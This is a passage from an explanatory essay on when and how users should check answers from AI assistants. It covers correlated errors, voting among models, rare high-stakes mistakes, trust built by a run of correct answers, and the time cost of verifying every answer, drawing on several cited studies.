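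Errors with a shared cause come in groups. Suppose the report covers ten people, with five answers about each, and the assistant confuses 2% of people with someone else and gets all five answers about them wrong. The expected number of errors is still one, but the chance of any error is 18%, compared with 64% if errors were independent. When there is an error, there are at least five. It therefore makes sense to check at least one answer about each person, and to check all the others about that person after finding a mistake. If each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong but we know nothing about how the errors are related, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

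Asking again or asking a similar model is also a risky way to check an answer, because the errors can share a cause. In one example from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, nine AI workers vote on an answer. Each worker normally has a 20% chance of being wrong, but in one case out of ten a shared problem raises that chance to 90%. The majority is wrong in 2% of the ordinary cases and nearly all of the others, or about 12% of cases overall. Adding more votes would barely reduce this error rate, but checking against a reference source that doesn't have the same problem could reduce it more.

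### Rare errors with severe consequences

The rule still works for rare errors, but users usually can't measure the error probability it requires. If a wrong drug dose would do harm equivalent to 10,000 hours of work, a two-minute check that catches 90% of errors is worthwhile unless the chance of an error is below about 1 in 270,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 810,000 checked answers without a serious error to show that the rate is that low. No library or clinic could collect such a sample, so it is sensible to check every dose.

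The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 hours as equal to a certain loss of one hour. A user who couldn't recover from the larger loss, such as a small charity that might miss its only grant deadline, has reason to check even when checking takes more time than it saves on average.

### What the user would do otherwise

An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time may still be the best source available if the alternative is a hurried web search that is wrong 5% of the time. The comparison should use the same questions for both methods and include the time each one takes.

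Suppose that on obscure subjects the assistant takes one minute and is wrong 10% of the time, while a reader's own search takes six minutes and is wrong 5% of the time. Searching takes five more minutes per question and avoids 5 errors per 100 questions, so it is better only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes. If a reference book can settle the question in two minutes, asking the assistant and then checking the book is better than searching, because it takes three minutes in total and leaves an error rate of 1%.

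Users need to end up with the right answer, and how often they do can differ from how often the model is right. *I'm Not Sure, But…* included a group who answered the medical questions without AI, mostly by searching the internet. They got 74% right, while people who saw the AI's plain answers got 64%. The AI was wrong on half of the questions by design. Its right answers raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and its wrong answers lowered it by about 32. If people reacted the same way to a better system, it would have to be right on about 75% of such questions before it raised their accuracy overall.

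Current products may well pass that test on many subjects, but users can still lose some of the benefit. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. The participants did worse than the models alone and no better than people using their ordinary resources. In an older shopping experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people decided faster with a language model than with a search engine, and their choices were often but not always as good.

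### After a run of correct answers

Finding no errors in twenty answers may not be enough reason to stop checking. Even if the twenty were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three at 95% confidence. The evidence is much weaker if the reader only found the answers plausible and didn't verify them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an assistant's record affects people's reliance on it. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, their confidence moved 14 points further towards the assistant's answer if the assistant had been right in all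 four earlier conversations than if it had been right half the time.

People also seemed more easily persuaded by a false argument when the assistant had a good record. When it argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, their confidence moved towards that answer by 46 points after the perfect record and by 23 after the mixed one, though these groups had only 24 and 21 people. Across the experiments, reliance was usually high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so a run of correct answers may mainly maintain the trust people already have.

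That evidence has to come from outside the conversation. When participants learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. A reader can get some feedback by checking a few random answers besides those the rule selects. Before reading the answers, it also helps to decide which subjects to check, so that a fluent answer can't change the decision.

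### Checking everything

In high-stakes work there is a good case for checking every answer, because people are poor at spotting errors by reading and one error can be enough to cause harm. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have punished lawyers for filing AI-generated text with fabricated citations, treating these as failures of professional verification. In the 50-answer report, checking every answer would take 100 minutes and cut the chance of a remaining error from 64% to about 10%.

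Checking every answer can use up the time the assistant saves. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes the extreme case: a user who always consults a perfect source avoids all errors but incurs the maximum possible cost. Some checks also cost more than they can save. In an example from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), testing a source costs 0.30 units and reduces the expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven AI models in the study ran the test anyway.

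A user who checks every answer still saves time if asking and checking together take less time than finding the answers by hand. If finding each of 50 answers by hand takes six minutes, the whole job takes 300 minutes. If asking the assistant takes one minute per question and checking takes two, the job takes 150 minutes. If each check also took six minutes, the job would take 350 minutes, which is longer than working by hand. Confirming a date on a known page or that a cited court case exists is usually quick. Confirming that no relevant case is missing can take as long as doing the research yourself, so an assistant saves little time there if an omission would be serious.
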